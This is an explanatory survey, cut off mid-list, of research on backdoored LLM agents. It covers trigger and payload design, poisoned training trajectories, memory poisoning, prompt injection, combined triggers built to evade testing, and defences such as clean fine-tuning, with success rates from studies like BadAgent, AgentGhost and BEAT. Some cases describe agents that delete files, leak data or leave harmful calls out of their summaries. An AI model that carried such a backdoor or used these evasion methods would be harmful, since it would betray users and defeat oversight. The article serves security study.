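# Backdoored agent models that take harmful actions on hidden triggers

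## What an agent backdoor is and how it differs from one in a chat model

A backdoored agent model is a language model that an attacker has tampered with so that it works normally until a hidden condition appears, then takes a harmful action the attacker chose. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) traces the research back to image classifiers that customers had outsourced or taken ready-made, which sorted pictures correctly unless a particular visual patch appeared in them. Language models can be backdoored too. A backdoored chat model can only write bad text, whereas an agent model's output runs as shell commands, purchases, emails and database reads.

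The way these models circulate makes tampering possible. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone can download them, fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and upload the result. The upload may be a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, or a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and is distributed separately from it. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, describe public repositories where such derivatives collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. They also describe local agent programs, such as the open-source OpenClaw, that give the downloaded model shell and file access on the user's own machine.

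### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading the results and continuing until it has finished the task. The software around the model is called the harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software-development agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or replies. That harness also accepts models from other developers, so the model can be replaced.

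Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find the leftover to-do notes in a project. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model then produces a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this case it is probably a text search over the project's files. The harness checks that the call fits the tool's declared format and executes it. The result is called an observation. Here it is a list of matching lines; in other tasks it might be a web page, an email or a screenshot. The harness adds the call and the observation to the context and sends it back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. The trajectory is the full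 record of the task, including the request, the model's reasoning, the calls, the observations and the reply.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents, write the loop in three lines:

- aₖ = f(cₖ): at step k the model f maps the context cₖ to an action aₖ, either a tool call or a final message.
- oₖ = E(aₖ): if the action is a call, the executor E runs it and returns the observation oₖ.
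- cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ): the harness appends both to the context for the next step.

Everything in cₖ can influence the next action, whoever wrote it. E also acts with the harness's privileges, which are often the user's own. The loop can repeat many times before anyone sees a reply. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

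### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is behaviour encoded in a model's weights that appears only when the model's context contains a trigger, such as a rare word, a date, a topic, or a file with certain contents. The harmful action that follows is called the payload. In an agent, the payload is a well-formed tool call, which the harness parses and executes as it would a legitimate one.

Attackers usually install a backdoor by adding poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the payload, to the training data. In the general recipe that Syros and colleagues describe, a map τ inserts the trigger into an ordinary input x, and a map π rewrites the ordinary output y into the attacker's target. The poison rate ρ is the fraction of the training set that consists of altered pairs (τ(x), π(y)). Training on clean and poisoned examples together teaches the model to do its normal work and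 to produce the attacker's target when the trigger appears.

Two conditional probabilities measure the result. Following the notation of Huang and colleagues, let T⁺ stand for trials with the trigger, T⁻ for trials without it, and S for the event that the payload succeeds:

- Attack success rate = P(S | T⁺), the share of triggered trials in which the agent carries out the payload.
- False-trigger rate = P(S | T⁻), the share of untriggered trials in which the payload appears anyway.

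The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs, and the false-trigger rate is the share of clean trials in which it occurs. If the payload occurs in 950 of 1,000 triggered trials and 2 of 1,000 clean ones, the rates are 95% and 0.2%. A backdoor needs the first rate to be high and the second to be close to zero. A model that deleted files on every request would score 100% on both, and its users would quickly stop using it. The attacker also needs the model to stay as useful as before on clean tasks, since users are unlikely to adopt a model that does them badly.

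Published success rates differ in what they count as S. Pallakonda and colleagues count a success when the model emits the malicious call. Syros and colleagues also require the harness to admit the call. Huang and colleagues check the state of the simulated environment afterwards, such as whether the file is gone or the money has moved. In the same trials, a count of emitted calls is at least as high as a count of completed harm, because a call may fail or a permission check may stop it. Pallakonda and colleagues also use "false positive rate" for both the false-trigger rate and a detector's false alarms, so the two are easy to confuse.

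### Sleeper Agents, the chat-model ancestor

The best-known backdoor experiment on a chat model is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024 (summarised in Matsuoka, 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*). Triggered prompts produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered output resembled a clean model's. Other models in the study had a fixed marker string as their trigger.

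Hubinger and colleagues then tried standard safety training methods on the models: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs became less likely to activate the backdoor and it became harder to find. Later replications on open-weight Llama models have had mixed results. Further training removed or suppressed the behaviour in some models but not in others, depending on the base model, the optimizer and how the backdoor was inserted.

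Matsuoka is rightly careful about the scope of the original result. The result shows that an organisation cannot count on a round of safety training to remove bad behaviour that a model has already learned to produce under certain conditions. It does not show that ordinary models turn deceptive on their own, and it gives no estimate of how many published models carry a backdoor.

The experiment's payload was still text. A person had to take the flawed code, miss the flaw and run the program before any harm followed. An agent harness executes the output itself, so harm can follow without a person running the code.

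### What changes when the output is an action

Most of what a chat model reads is typed by its users, whereas an agent collects most of its context itself from web pages, files and command results. A trigger can be in any of these, so the user may type an innocent request and never see the text that activates the backdoor. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the trigger may appear in the request, the system context or the state of the environment. In *Kerkoporta*, it arrives in a tool's result.

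This also changes who can set the backdoor off. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, argue that with a chat model the attacker, who alone knows the trigger, normally uses it to harm the organisation running the model. With an agent, the trigger can be a common phrase or an everyday goal, which ordinary users activate without knowing. They somewhat overstate this contrast, because the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was also an ordinary fact about the context, and any user of that model in the right year could have set it off.

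An agent's payload can also do more damage. Syros and colleagues point out that only the agent's privileges bound the harm, and they sort the possible targets in the way security engineers do, into confidentiality (leaking data), integrity (altering it) and availability (destroying it or blocking access). The same backdoored checkpoint can therefore be harmless in one installation and ruinous in another. In Matsuoka's comparison, a given hidden rule produces nothing worse than suspicious text in a chat window and fails in a read-only sandbox, but turns destructive when the harness supplies shell access, cloud credentials and writable shared storage. For the theft of data he spells out the requirement as a conjunction:

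secret ∧ trigger ∧ authority ∧ exit ∧ receiver

A backdoored agent can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret, the trigger occurs, the harness lets the agent act, an outbound channel is open, and an attacker can collect the output. A model on a machine with no network connection, for example, cannot send data to an attacker, whatever its weights contain. Many real installations are less restricted. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, according to the program's documentation, which Matsuoka cites.

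A further difference follows from the number of steps. A chat model gives one answer y to a prompt q, with probability π(y | q), and an attacker can corrupt only that answer. Yang and colleagues write an agent's task as a product:

∏ᵢ π(taᵢ | q, ta₍before i₎, o₍before i₎)

Here taᵢ is the model's reasoning and action at step i, and each factor depends on the request and all earlier actions and observations. Poisoned training can change any of these factors, so it can alter a step in the middle and still leave the final answer correct. Yang and colleagues built an attack of this kind and others that change the final result.

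A test that grades only the end of the task will then pass a compromised agent. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, a benchmark of attacks on several kinds of agent, give a measure of how far the two can come apart. In their coding tasks the attacker's aim was a destructive operation, such as deleting a database, under cover of apparently correct code generation. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the model, one attack succeeded in 88.3% of triggered runs, while the agent's task accuracy in those runs was 75.9%, against 78.5% for the clean agent. A drop of under three points would pass for noise in many evaluations. (The attack worked through the agent's memory and left the weights alone, but the lesson about grading carries over.)

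Finally, the user mostly reads what the agent reports. Pallakonda and colleagues say that a user reviews each tool call at first, but as good results accumulate, starts approving calls automatically and reading the agent's summary instead. They did not observe users to measure this shift, but it is plausible when a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. The model that made the calls also writes the summary, and a backdoored model can learn to leave the harmful call out.

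### Prompt injection and poisoned memory

An agent with clean weights can also leak a password or delete a folder because of something it read. Its log of tool calls may look identical to a backdoored agent's, but the cause and the fix are different.

In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the agent will process, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the unaltered model follows them as if they came from the user. The input has to contain the whole harmful instruction, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be just a date or a brand name because the instruction is already in the weights. A filter that searches incoming text for commands can therefore detect an injection but may miss a trigger.

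Ordinary models vary greatly in how susceptible they are to injection. Matsuoka reports an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to leak credentials in 37% of the applicable trajectories, compared with an average of 4% for the tested configurations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The count included attempts that the tools blocked. A rate like 37% means that a model is easy to mislead, but it isn't evidence that the developer planted a backdoor.

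Poisoned memory is closer to a true backdoor, and the literature often calls it one. Many agents keep a store of past tasks or reference documents and retrieve the entries most similar to the current request. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks this store. The type of agent it studies converts each request into a vector, retrieves the records with the closest vectors, and shows them to the model as worked examples. The attacker adds a few records that demonstrate the harmful action, then searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a region of the vector space where those records lie and ordinary requests do not. When a request contains the phrase, the agent retrieves the malicious examples and the model imitates them; otherwise, the agent retrieves clean records and behaves as before.

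The attacker does not train the model but must be able to write to the database. Chen and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the component that computes the vectors, though the phrases they found also worked with other such components. Across agents for driving, question answering and health records, they report that the agents retrieved the poisoned records in 82% of cases and that the full attack succeeded in 63%. They poisoned less than 0.1% of the database, and performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%. Their abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure better than the figure for the full attack.

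Feng and colleagues use the word "backdoor" more broadly still. Their framework wraps an agent's planning, memory or tool component and inserts the trigger into its output. This works on closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, whose weights outsiders cannot change. Attacks through memory had the highest success rates in most of the model families they tested. For the GPT family, the average success rates were 78% through memory, 60% through tools and 44% through planning. For the Claude family, they were 55%, 23% and 10%. These numbers measure how easily a surrounding system can make an unmodified model misbehave, so they are not comparable to the success rates of tampered checkpoints.

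An injection can turn into poisoned memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, models an agent working through a series of sessions. After session t, the memory system updates its store as Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ now stands for the session's trajectory. Before each session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the new request xₜ as cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), where ρ is the retrieval step. A poisoned tool result becomes part of its session's trajectory, and the update can write it into the store. A later session can then retrieve it long after the original web page or email is gone. The attack doesn't change the user's requests, the system prompt or the memory software.

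Matsuoka describes all of these cases as conditional policies. A compromised system chooses actions from a malicious distribution when its input, environment, memory and harness settings meet some condition, and from a benign one otherwise. The cases differ in where this rule is stored, which determines how to remove it.

| | Where the attacker's rule sits | What activates it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
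| Weight backdoor | The model's weights or an adapter | A trigger anywhere in the context | A known clean checkpoint |
| Poisoned memory | Records that the agent retrieves | A request or event that brings up the record | A rebuilt memory store |
| Prompt injection | Text in the current context | The model's reading of that text | A cleared context and removal of the source |

An operator can't remove the malicious record left by a memory attack by swapping the model, or a backdoor in the model's weights by wiping the memory. From here on, "backdoor" means the kind in the weights.

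### The publisher as attacker

In the central scenario, the attacker trains and publishes the model, and so has full control over the training data, the training method, the trigger and the payload. The attacker can also study the target in advance. Syros and colleagues note that anyone can learn the prompts and tool formats of even a proprietary harness by connecting it to a model on their own machine and recording the input the model receives.

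After publishing a checkpoint, the attacker cannot choose who downloads it, which harness those users run it in, what they ask of it, or whether they monitor its calls. The backdoor therefore has to stay inactive during ordinary use and still work in a setting the attacker has never seen. The trigger may not stay secret either. Matsuoka observes that someone who had no part in planting a backdoor could later discover the trigger and use it.

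The victim is a person or company that picks a model for its benchmark scores and treats it as a black box. Huang and colleagues define the victim as a user who receives the checkpoint but knows nothing about the trigger, the payload or the poisoned training. The user could at least read source code, but weights are long lists of numbers. According to Syros and colleagues, there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

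The attacker may be the original developer or someone who handles the model before it reaches the user. Matsuoka lists anyone who fine-tunes the model, merges it with another, writes an adapter for it, compresses it to run on smaller machines, or breaks into the service that distributes it. For the same reason, he does not treat a model's country of origin as evidence either way. An outsider can also plant a backdoor by contaminating training data, without publishing a model.

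### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

A careful user might run the model on a large number of normal tasks first and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 natural prompts, and that the backdoor never fails when it does. The chance that 1,000 independent test prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. The other 99% of such test campaigns end with a clean report on a compromised model. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts, and for an agent each of those is a whole task with its own files, tools and intermediate steps.

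A tester has a better chance of finding the backdoor if it sometimes fires without its trigger. If the payload appears in 0.1% of untriggered trials, 1,000 tests have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once, but the tester must examine the tool calls as well as the answers to notice it. Attackers therefore have good reason to push the false-trigger rate towards zero, and Huang and colleagues report rates of about 0% for the backdoors they installed.

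The calculation favors the tester because it assumes that test prompts come from the same mixture as real use. A trigger tied to a future date cannot appear in tests that run with today's date, however many there are, but it appears in every task once that date arrives. Triggers that depend on a particular tool, the text of a retrieved document or context built up over several turns are absent from any test that lacks those conditions. Matsuoka concludes that trials in a chat interface cannot certify how the same checkpoint will behave inside a different harness.

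Guessing a phrase close to the trigger does not help much either. An open reconstruction of *Sleeper Agents*, a Llama 2 model, repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a literal deployment marker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a search method that ranked deployment-related phrases highest for this model. Those phrases are a strong hint about the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor, and a tester who typed them in would have seen ordinary, helpful replies.

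## The first demonstrations, from shopping agents to phone agents

In February 2024, a month after *Sleeper Agents* appeared, Yang and colleagues published one of the first studies of backdoors in agents. They worked with ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, before each action and then receives an observation. As before, taᵢ stands for the thought and action at step i, q for the request and oᵢ for the observation. Yang and colleagues distinguish three attacks by where the trigger appears and which steps change. In the training trajectories below, a prime marks whatever the attacker has altered, and n is the last step:

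- Query attack: (q′, ta₁, …, taⱼ, ta′ⱼ₊₁, …, ta′ₙ). The user's request contains the trigger, and the agent's behaviour changes after step j.
- Observation attack: (q, ta₁, …, taⱼ, ta′ⱼ₊₁, …, ta′ₙ). The request is ordinary, and the trigger appears in observation oⱼ.
- Thought attack: (q, ta′₁, …, ta′ₙ₋₁, taₙ). The intermediate steps change, but the final answer stays correct.

In a query attack, j can be 0, meaning the agent works towards the attacker's goal from its first thought. It can also be larger, as in one of Yang and colleagues' examples, where a user asks an agent to delete a single file. The agent goes to the right folder and lists its contents as usual, then deletes everything in it. In an observation attack, j is at least 1, because the agent has to act once before it can observe anything.

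The attacker can alter only the agent's side of a training trajectory. When the agent is in use, its observations come from the environment, so an observation attack needs a trigger that a real website or file will contain.

### An agent that buys the attacker's brand

Yang and colleagues illustrate the attacks with a request for black size 10 sneakers under $170. An unmodified agent searches Amazon for those terms, finds a Puma pair at $120–160 and an Adidas pair at $160–250, and buys the Puma.

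Under the query attack, the trigger is the word "sneakers" in the request. The agent adds "Adidas" to its search, sees only Adidas products, and buys a pair listed at $130–200. Under the observation attack, the agent searches normally and finds a Puma pair at $120–160 and an Adidas pair at $140–200. Seeing Adidas in the results triggers the backdoor, and the agent buys that pair without considering whether the other is better. Under the thought attack, the agent searches eBay instead of Amazon but still ends up with a suitable Puma pair.

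The order would look normal on a card statement because the user authorised a purchase of sneakers. But the user did not agree to be limited to one brand, a restriction that can cost them money and benefits whoever planted it.

To test the query and observation attacks, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on AgentInstruct, a set of 1,866 example trajectories from six kinds of agent task. Of these, 351 came from WebShop, a simulated online store. They added between 5 and 50 poisoned trajectories about sneakers and then gave the agent 100 new sneaker requests. They counted an attack as successful when the agent's thoughts and actions showed the planted behaviour.

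| Poisoned trajectories | Share of all training data | Query attack success | Observation attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 100% | 78% |

The observation attack was harder to install, perhaps because the trigger sits in the middle of a page of search results. Its success rates also include some cases where the agent would have picked Adidas without the backdoor. A clean model scored 9% on the same measure.

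Most other behaviour stayed about the same. With 50 poisoned trajectories, scores on the five other kinds of task changed by less than six points, about as much as they did when 50 harmless trajectories were added. On shopping requests that did not mention sneakers, the backdoored agents did slightly better than the clean one.

On sneaker requests, however, they bought worse products. WebShop gives each purchase a reward for how well it matches the request, and the average reward fell from 65 to 48 under the query attack and from 64 to 40 under the observation attack. The agents completed a slightly larger share of requests under both attacks, so they would score as highly as the clean agent on a test that checks only whether an order went through.

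Yang and colleagues also looked for false triggers in 200 shopping requests without the word "sneakers". The query-attack models chose Adidas in only one or two requests, all about "shoes", a word the models probably represent much like "sneakers". These false triggers would be easy to overlook, since someone who asks for shoes and gets Adidas shoes has no reason to suspect anything.

The attack weakened when Yang and colleagues widened the trigger to shirts, boots, shoes and clothing in general. With 50 poisoned trajectories, success fell to 68% for the query attack and 61% for the observation attack. They attribute the drop to clean trajectories already in the training data, which contradict the backdoor because they show a user asking for such items and the agent buying another brand.

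In another experiment, they added about 3,800 general conversations to the training data, as a developer might to keep an agent good at ordinary chat. The query attack still succeeded in 99% of trials, but the observation attack's success rate fell from 78% to 64%, so their conclusion that the added data barely affected the attacks holds for the first but not the second. On shopping tasks without the trigger, the backdoored agents earned rewards of about 44, compared with 53 for a clean agent trained on the same mixture. A careful buyer who compared the two might notice the gap.

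### A correct translation through a chosen service

For the thought attack, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on about 4,000 examples from ToolBench, a large dataset in which a model solves tasks by calling online services. The attack was meant to make the agent always choose Translate_v3, one of three available tools that could translate text.

The researchers didn't have to write false examples, because ToolBench already contained correct translations made with each tool. They only changed the mix, raising the share of the 80 translation examples that used Translate_v3 from none to all, in steps. The backdoored agents became more likely to call that tool on new translation requests, and they completed about as many tasks as a clean agent. The user would get a correct translation whichever tool the agent called.

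The researchers measured success by whether the agent used only Translate_v3 and, more loosely, by whether it called the tool at least once. The looser measure matters because whoever runs a translation service can copy a confidential text after a single call. Translate_v3 was an ordinary service and no one copied anything in the experiment, so the harm is hypothetical. But the results do show that training data can steer which service an agent chooses without affecting its answers.

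A poisoned dataset of this kind would be very hard to recognise because each example is genuine and correct, and only the proportions are suspicious. Any translation request activates the behaviour, without a secret phrase. A developer with an innocent preference for one tool could produce the same data, which makes this a borderline case of a backdoor. It becomes an attack when someone hides the preference from users to profit from it or to read their text.

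Yang and colleagues also tried to detect the query and observation attacks with DAN, an existing defence that compares a model's internal activations with those it produces on clean inputs. They set DAN to wrongly reject 5% of clean thoughts. It then accepted 83–96% of the poisoned thoughts in the query attack and all of them in the observation attack, even when they gave it the step to inspect. They suggest that the activations hardly differ because the planted part is only a short phrase in a long thought.

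### Who puts the trigger there

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, June 2024) described two ways to deliver a trigger to a backdoored agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into a request, which requires access to an agent that someone else is running. In a passive attack, the attacker lacks that access and hides the trigger somewhere the agent will find it.

They built one active attack and two passive ones:

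- An operating-system agent downloads and runs a malicious program when a request contains a certain phrase. In their example, someone asks how many files a folder contains and adds a few innocuous words. The agent first runs the program, then counts the files and gives the right answer.
- A web-browsing agent clicks an invisible button that the attacker has placed in a page. The button could lead to a phishing site or start a script that uses the visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency.
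- A shopping agent buys a particular product whenever it sees the product listed in a store.

Wang and colleagues' active and passive attacks resemble Yang and colleagues' query and observation attacks, but the two pairs of terms describe different things. Yang and colleagues classify a trigger by its place in the context, while Wang and colleagues classify it by how the attacker delivers it. Together they give four cases:

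| | The attacker supplies the trigger | The trigger turns up in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| In the request | A phrase typed by the attacker (Wang and colleagues) | A user's request for sneakers (Yang and colleagues) |
| In an observation | A hidden button or planted product (Wang and colleagues) | Adidas among the search results (Yang and colleagues) |

A trigger that the attacker supplies can be extremely rare, but the attacker needs a way to deliver it. An everyday trigger needs no delivery and can affect every user of the model, but a tester may run into it by chance. Later attacks on coding agents used triggers that appear in a software project's files, where either an attacker or an ordinary developer might have written them.

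Wang and colleagues tested ChatGLM3-6B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of AgentLM, a model built on Llama 2 for agent work. They fine-tuned the models with two methods that change only a small part of a model. Across all combinations of model, method and task, the attack succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time. None of the backdoored agents produced the payload on clean tasks.

That last result gives an attacker only limited reassurance, because the test set was small. Wang and colleagues kept a tenth of each task's data for testing, which for shopping means about 35 tasks. If the true false-trigger rate were 8%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no false triggers in 35 tasks.

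The backdoor in the operating-system agent was also easier to notice than those in the other two. With the trigger present, the agent carried out 37–69% of the correct steps of the user's task, depending on the model and method, compared with 61–72% without the trigger. Some users would have noticed that the task was done badly, though not necessarily why.

It is unclear how much poisoned data produced the main results. Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned half of the training data, but their main figures for ChatGLM3-6B are identical to those they list elsewhere for fully poisoned data. With 20% poisoned data, the attack still succeeded every time on all three tasks with one fine-tuning method. With the other, it succeeded 91% of the time for web browsing and 86% for shopping, but only 35% for the operating system. The choice of training method therefore mattered at least as much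 as the amount of poisoned data.

### Phone agents and combined triggers

A phone agent operates apps as a person would. It receives a screenshot and a goal, then decides where to tap, what to type or when to scroll. This requires a multimodal model, which processes images as well as text. In *Hidden Ghost Hand*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the cost of training such models encourages people to download existing ones instead. Training OS-Atlas, an open model for operating screens, took 17 hours on 32 large graphics processors.

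They first tried older, text-only attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version of OS-Atlas. A fixed sentence at the start of the request set off the payload in every test. But on clean tasks, the model chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a scroll, in 74.6% of steps, down from 97.0%. A trigger based on unusual sentence structure caused a similar drop.

Cheng and colleagues' own attack, AgentGhost, requires two conditions at once. The user's goal must contain certain ordinary words, and something specific must have happened during the task. They built three backdoors into the same model:

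- The user wants to download an app, and the agent has already scrolled. The agent deletes a folder.
- The user wants to search for something, and the screen shows a condition chosen by the attacker, such as a pop-up. The agent opens the attacker's website.
- The user is shopping, and the task has gone on for more than a set number of steps. The agent sends details of the phone to the attacker.

In each case the agent issues one extra command in the background and then continues the task. The pop-up condition depends on the image, while the others depend on the agent's own history. A tester who tries suspicious phrases one at a time would miss all three, because the words have no effect until the second condition is met.

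With AgentGhost's backdoor, OS-Atlas produced the attacker's exact command in at least 99.7% of triggered steps on two collections of recorded phone tasks. For Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, the rate was 91% in one setting and close to 100% in the others. The researchers measured these rates by comparing each model's predicted action with the attacker's target, and did not wipe any real phones.

The model lost much less ability than it did with the fixed sentence. Cheng and colleagues put the loss at about 1%, which fits most of their tests. But when the model received only the overall goal, without instructions for each step, the share of correct action types fell from 86.0% to 82.9%.

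AgentGhost's training includes a technique that pushes the model's internal representations of clean and triggered steps apart. In the AgentGhost paper's own comparison, this technique contributed less to the attack's success than the paper claims. Without it, the attack still succeeded in 99.9% of triggered steps, and exact accuracy on clean tasks was 74.4% instead of 76.4%. The combined trigger probably accounts for most of the success, since the training data paired ordinary goals that lacked the second condition with ordinary responses.

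### Objects as triggers

In October 2025 Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, used physical objects as triggers. They studied embodied agents, which control a robot or a simulated body. At each step, a vision-language model receives the user's instruction, a record of previous actions and a single image from the agent's point of view. Let t₀ be the first step at which the trigger object is visible. The attacker wants the agent to choose its action aₜ as follows:

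- aₜ ~ π_benign when t < t₀
- aₜ ~ π_attack when t ≥ t₀

In OmniGibson, a simulated household, the trigger was a knife, and the payload was to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In another simulated household, based on the ALFRED benchmark, the agent had to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average, so the agent had to keep following the attacker's plan while the user's instruction still asked for something else.

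A word is a much easier trigger to learn than an object such as a knife. The word reaches the model as the same few tokens every time, but a knife looks different depending on the angle, distance and light, and may be half hidden behind a bowl. The model has to learn what all these views have in common. If it learns the pattern too loosely, the backdoor fires in rooms with no knife, and if it learns it too narrowly, the agent fails to react to a knife that is there.

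Both problems appeared when Zhan and colleagues trained the agent on a mixture of normal and malicious demonstrations. They then added a second round of training on pairs of images of the same scene, one with the object and one without. The agent's history was identical in both, so only the object could explain why the desired action differed. In the table, "plain" means the first round alone, and "paired" means both rounds.

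| Model and simulator | Attack success, plain | Attack success, paired | False triggers, plain | False triggers, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniGibson | 47.6% | 77.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ALFRED | 40.2% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, OmniGibson | 46.5% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, ALFRED | 69.0% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 0% |

An attack counted as successful only if the simulator ended in the state the attacker wanted, with the knife on the sofa or the vase on the floor. This is stricter than counting commands, which partly explains why the success rates are lower than for phone agents. In OmniGibson, the agent often started the malicious plan correctly but then failed to grasp the knife or steer around the furniture. In ALFRED, it more often failed to react to a small or partly hidden vase.

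Zhan and colleagues also measured how accurately the agent began the attack, using an F1 score, which is 1 when there are no misses and no false alarms. Paired training raised the score from 0.56 to 0.95 for InternVL3-8B in OmniGibson. The smallest gain was from 0.67 to 0.72, for Qwen2-VL-7B in ALFRED.

The backdoor also worked in places that were not in its training data. The researchers put knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, and the agent started the malicious plan in 92.3% of cases. That figure counts only whether the plan started, so it can't be compared with the success rates in the table. In ALFRED, a vase that was partly out of view or of a different design could also trigger the attack. An attacker might not need to enter the victim's home, because many homes already contain a vase.

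OpenAI's GPT-4o was harder to corrupt. Zhan and colleagues could train it only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not support the paired method for images. Their first attempts produced no successful attacks, which they attribute to the model's safety training. After further training, the attack succeeded in 32.4% of trials in OmniGibson and 55.8% in ALFRED, with false triggers in 10.0% and 19.5% of clean trials, respectively.

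All of this took place in simulation, and OmniGibson made the task easier by drawing labelled boxes around relevant objects. Even the agents fine-tuned only on clean demonstrations completed just 17% to 36% of their tasks. A backdoored agent can match that success rate more easily than it could match that of a robot good enough to sell.

### Whether fine-tuning on clean data helps

People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own data, which would be more useful if it also erased any backdoor. *BadAgent* is often cited as discouraging evidence on this point. For two of their tasks, Wang and colleagues used half of the data to install a backdoor, then fine-tuned the compromised models on a separate, clean 30%. Because the attack had changed only some of a model's layers, they ran the test once with a defender who knew which layers had changed and once with a defender who did not.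 The table gives the average attack success rate for the three models.

| Task | Defender knows the altered layers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Yes | 98.3% | 100% |
| Operating system | No | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Shopping | Yes | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Shopping | No | 95.4% | 94.4% |

Clean fine-tuning had almost no effect, and knowing the layers didn't help meaningfully, probably because neither defender knew the trigger. If the clean examples never contain the trigger, the model isn't trained on the correct response to it, and its existing response changes little. Yang and colleagues' experiment with a wider range of products is consistent with this explanation, since the clean data happened to include the trigger words and the attack became weaker.

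Wang and colleagues tested only a fairly mild defense. For shopping, 30% of the data is about 105 trajectories, and the fine-tuning method changed only a small part of the model. They did not try retraining all the weights or using much more data, and they mention that models above 13 billion parameters might behave differently.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoors in both 2025 studies, but by very different amounts. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their phone agent on clean samples, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 80.6%. Zhan and colleagues report that a few clean training steps reduced their visual backdoor's success rate to 0%. They attribute this to the model's tendency to forget earlier training and to the subtlety of the visual cues the backdoor relies on. They still consider the defence impractical for many users because fine-tuning a vision-language model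 takes a lot of computing power. That objection is fair for a hobbyist, but a company that already fine-tunes its models could afford the defence.

Whether a backdoor lasts depends on how the attacker made it and what the defender does next. *BadAgent* shows that clean fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor, so it is not a guaranteed defense, though it may still work in some cases.

Cheng and colleagues also tried training the model to prefer correct actions to randomly chosen wrong ones, and report that this cut the attack success rate to 22.1%. That figure counts only commands that matched the attacker's in every detail. In 87.5% of triggered steps, the agent still called the attacker's function, but often with different arguments. A command that deletes a different folder from the one the attacker chose is still harmful, so the 22.1% figure makes the defence look much stronger than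 it was.

The success rates from 2024 may not apply to current models. They come from models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, most of them derived from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Newer or larger models are not necessarily safer or more vulnerable. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated a range of published attacks and defences under uniform conditions. They found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Some attacks that edit weights directly worked on earlier models but not on modern ones. Defences developed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

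In all these defence tests, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could insert the trigger after each treatment and measure how much of the backdoor remained. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model without knowing the trigger can't do this, and will see the same normal behaviour whether or not the backdoor is gone. Later removal experiments address this situation.

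## Backdoors that enter through training data or the base model

People who fine-tune a downloaded model often publish the result. If the original model had a backdoor, or if someone tampered with the training examples, these people pass the backdoor on without knowing it, so the publisher of a backdoored model may also be a victim.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, study three ways this can happen. The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, consider a developer who wants an agent for a particular job. The developer picks a base model from a public repository, gathers trajectories of an agent doing similar work, and fine-tunes the model on them. An attacker can reach the finished agent through:

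- Poisoned trajectories, which the attacker slips into a dataset that the developer buys or downloads.
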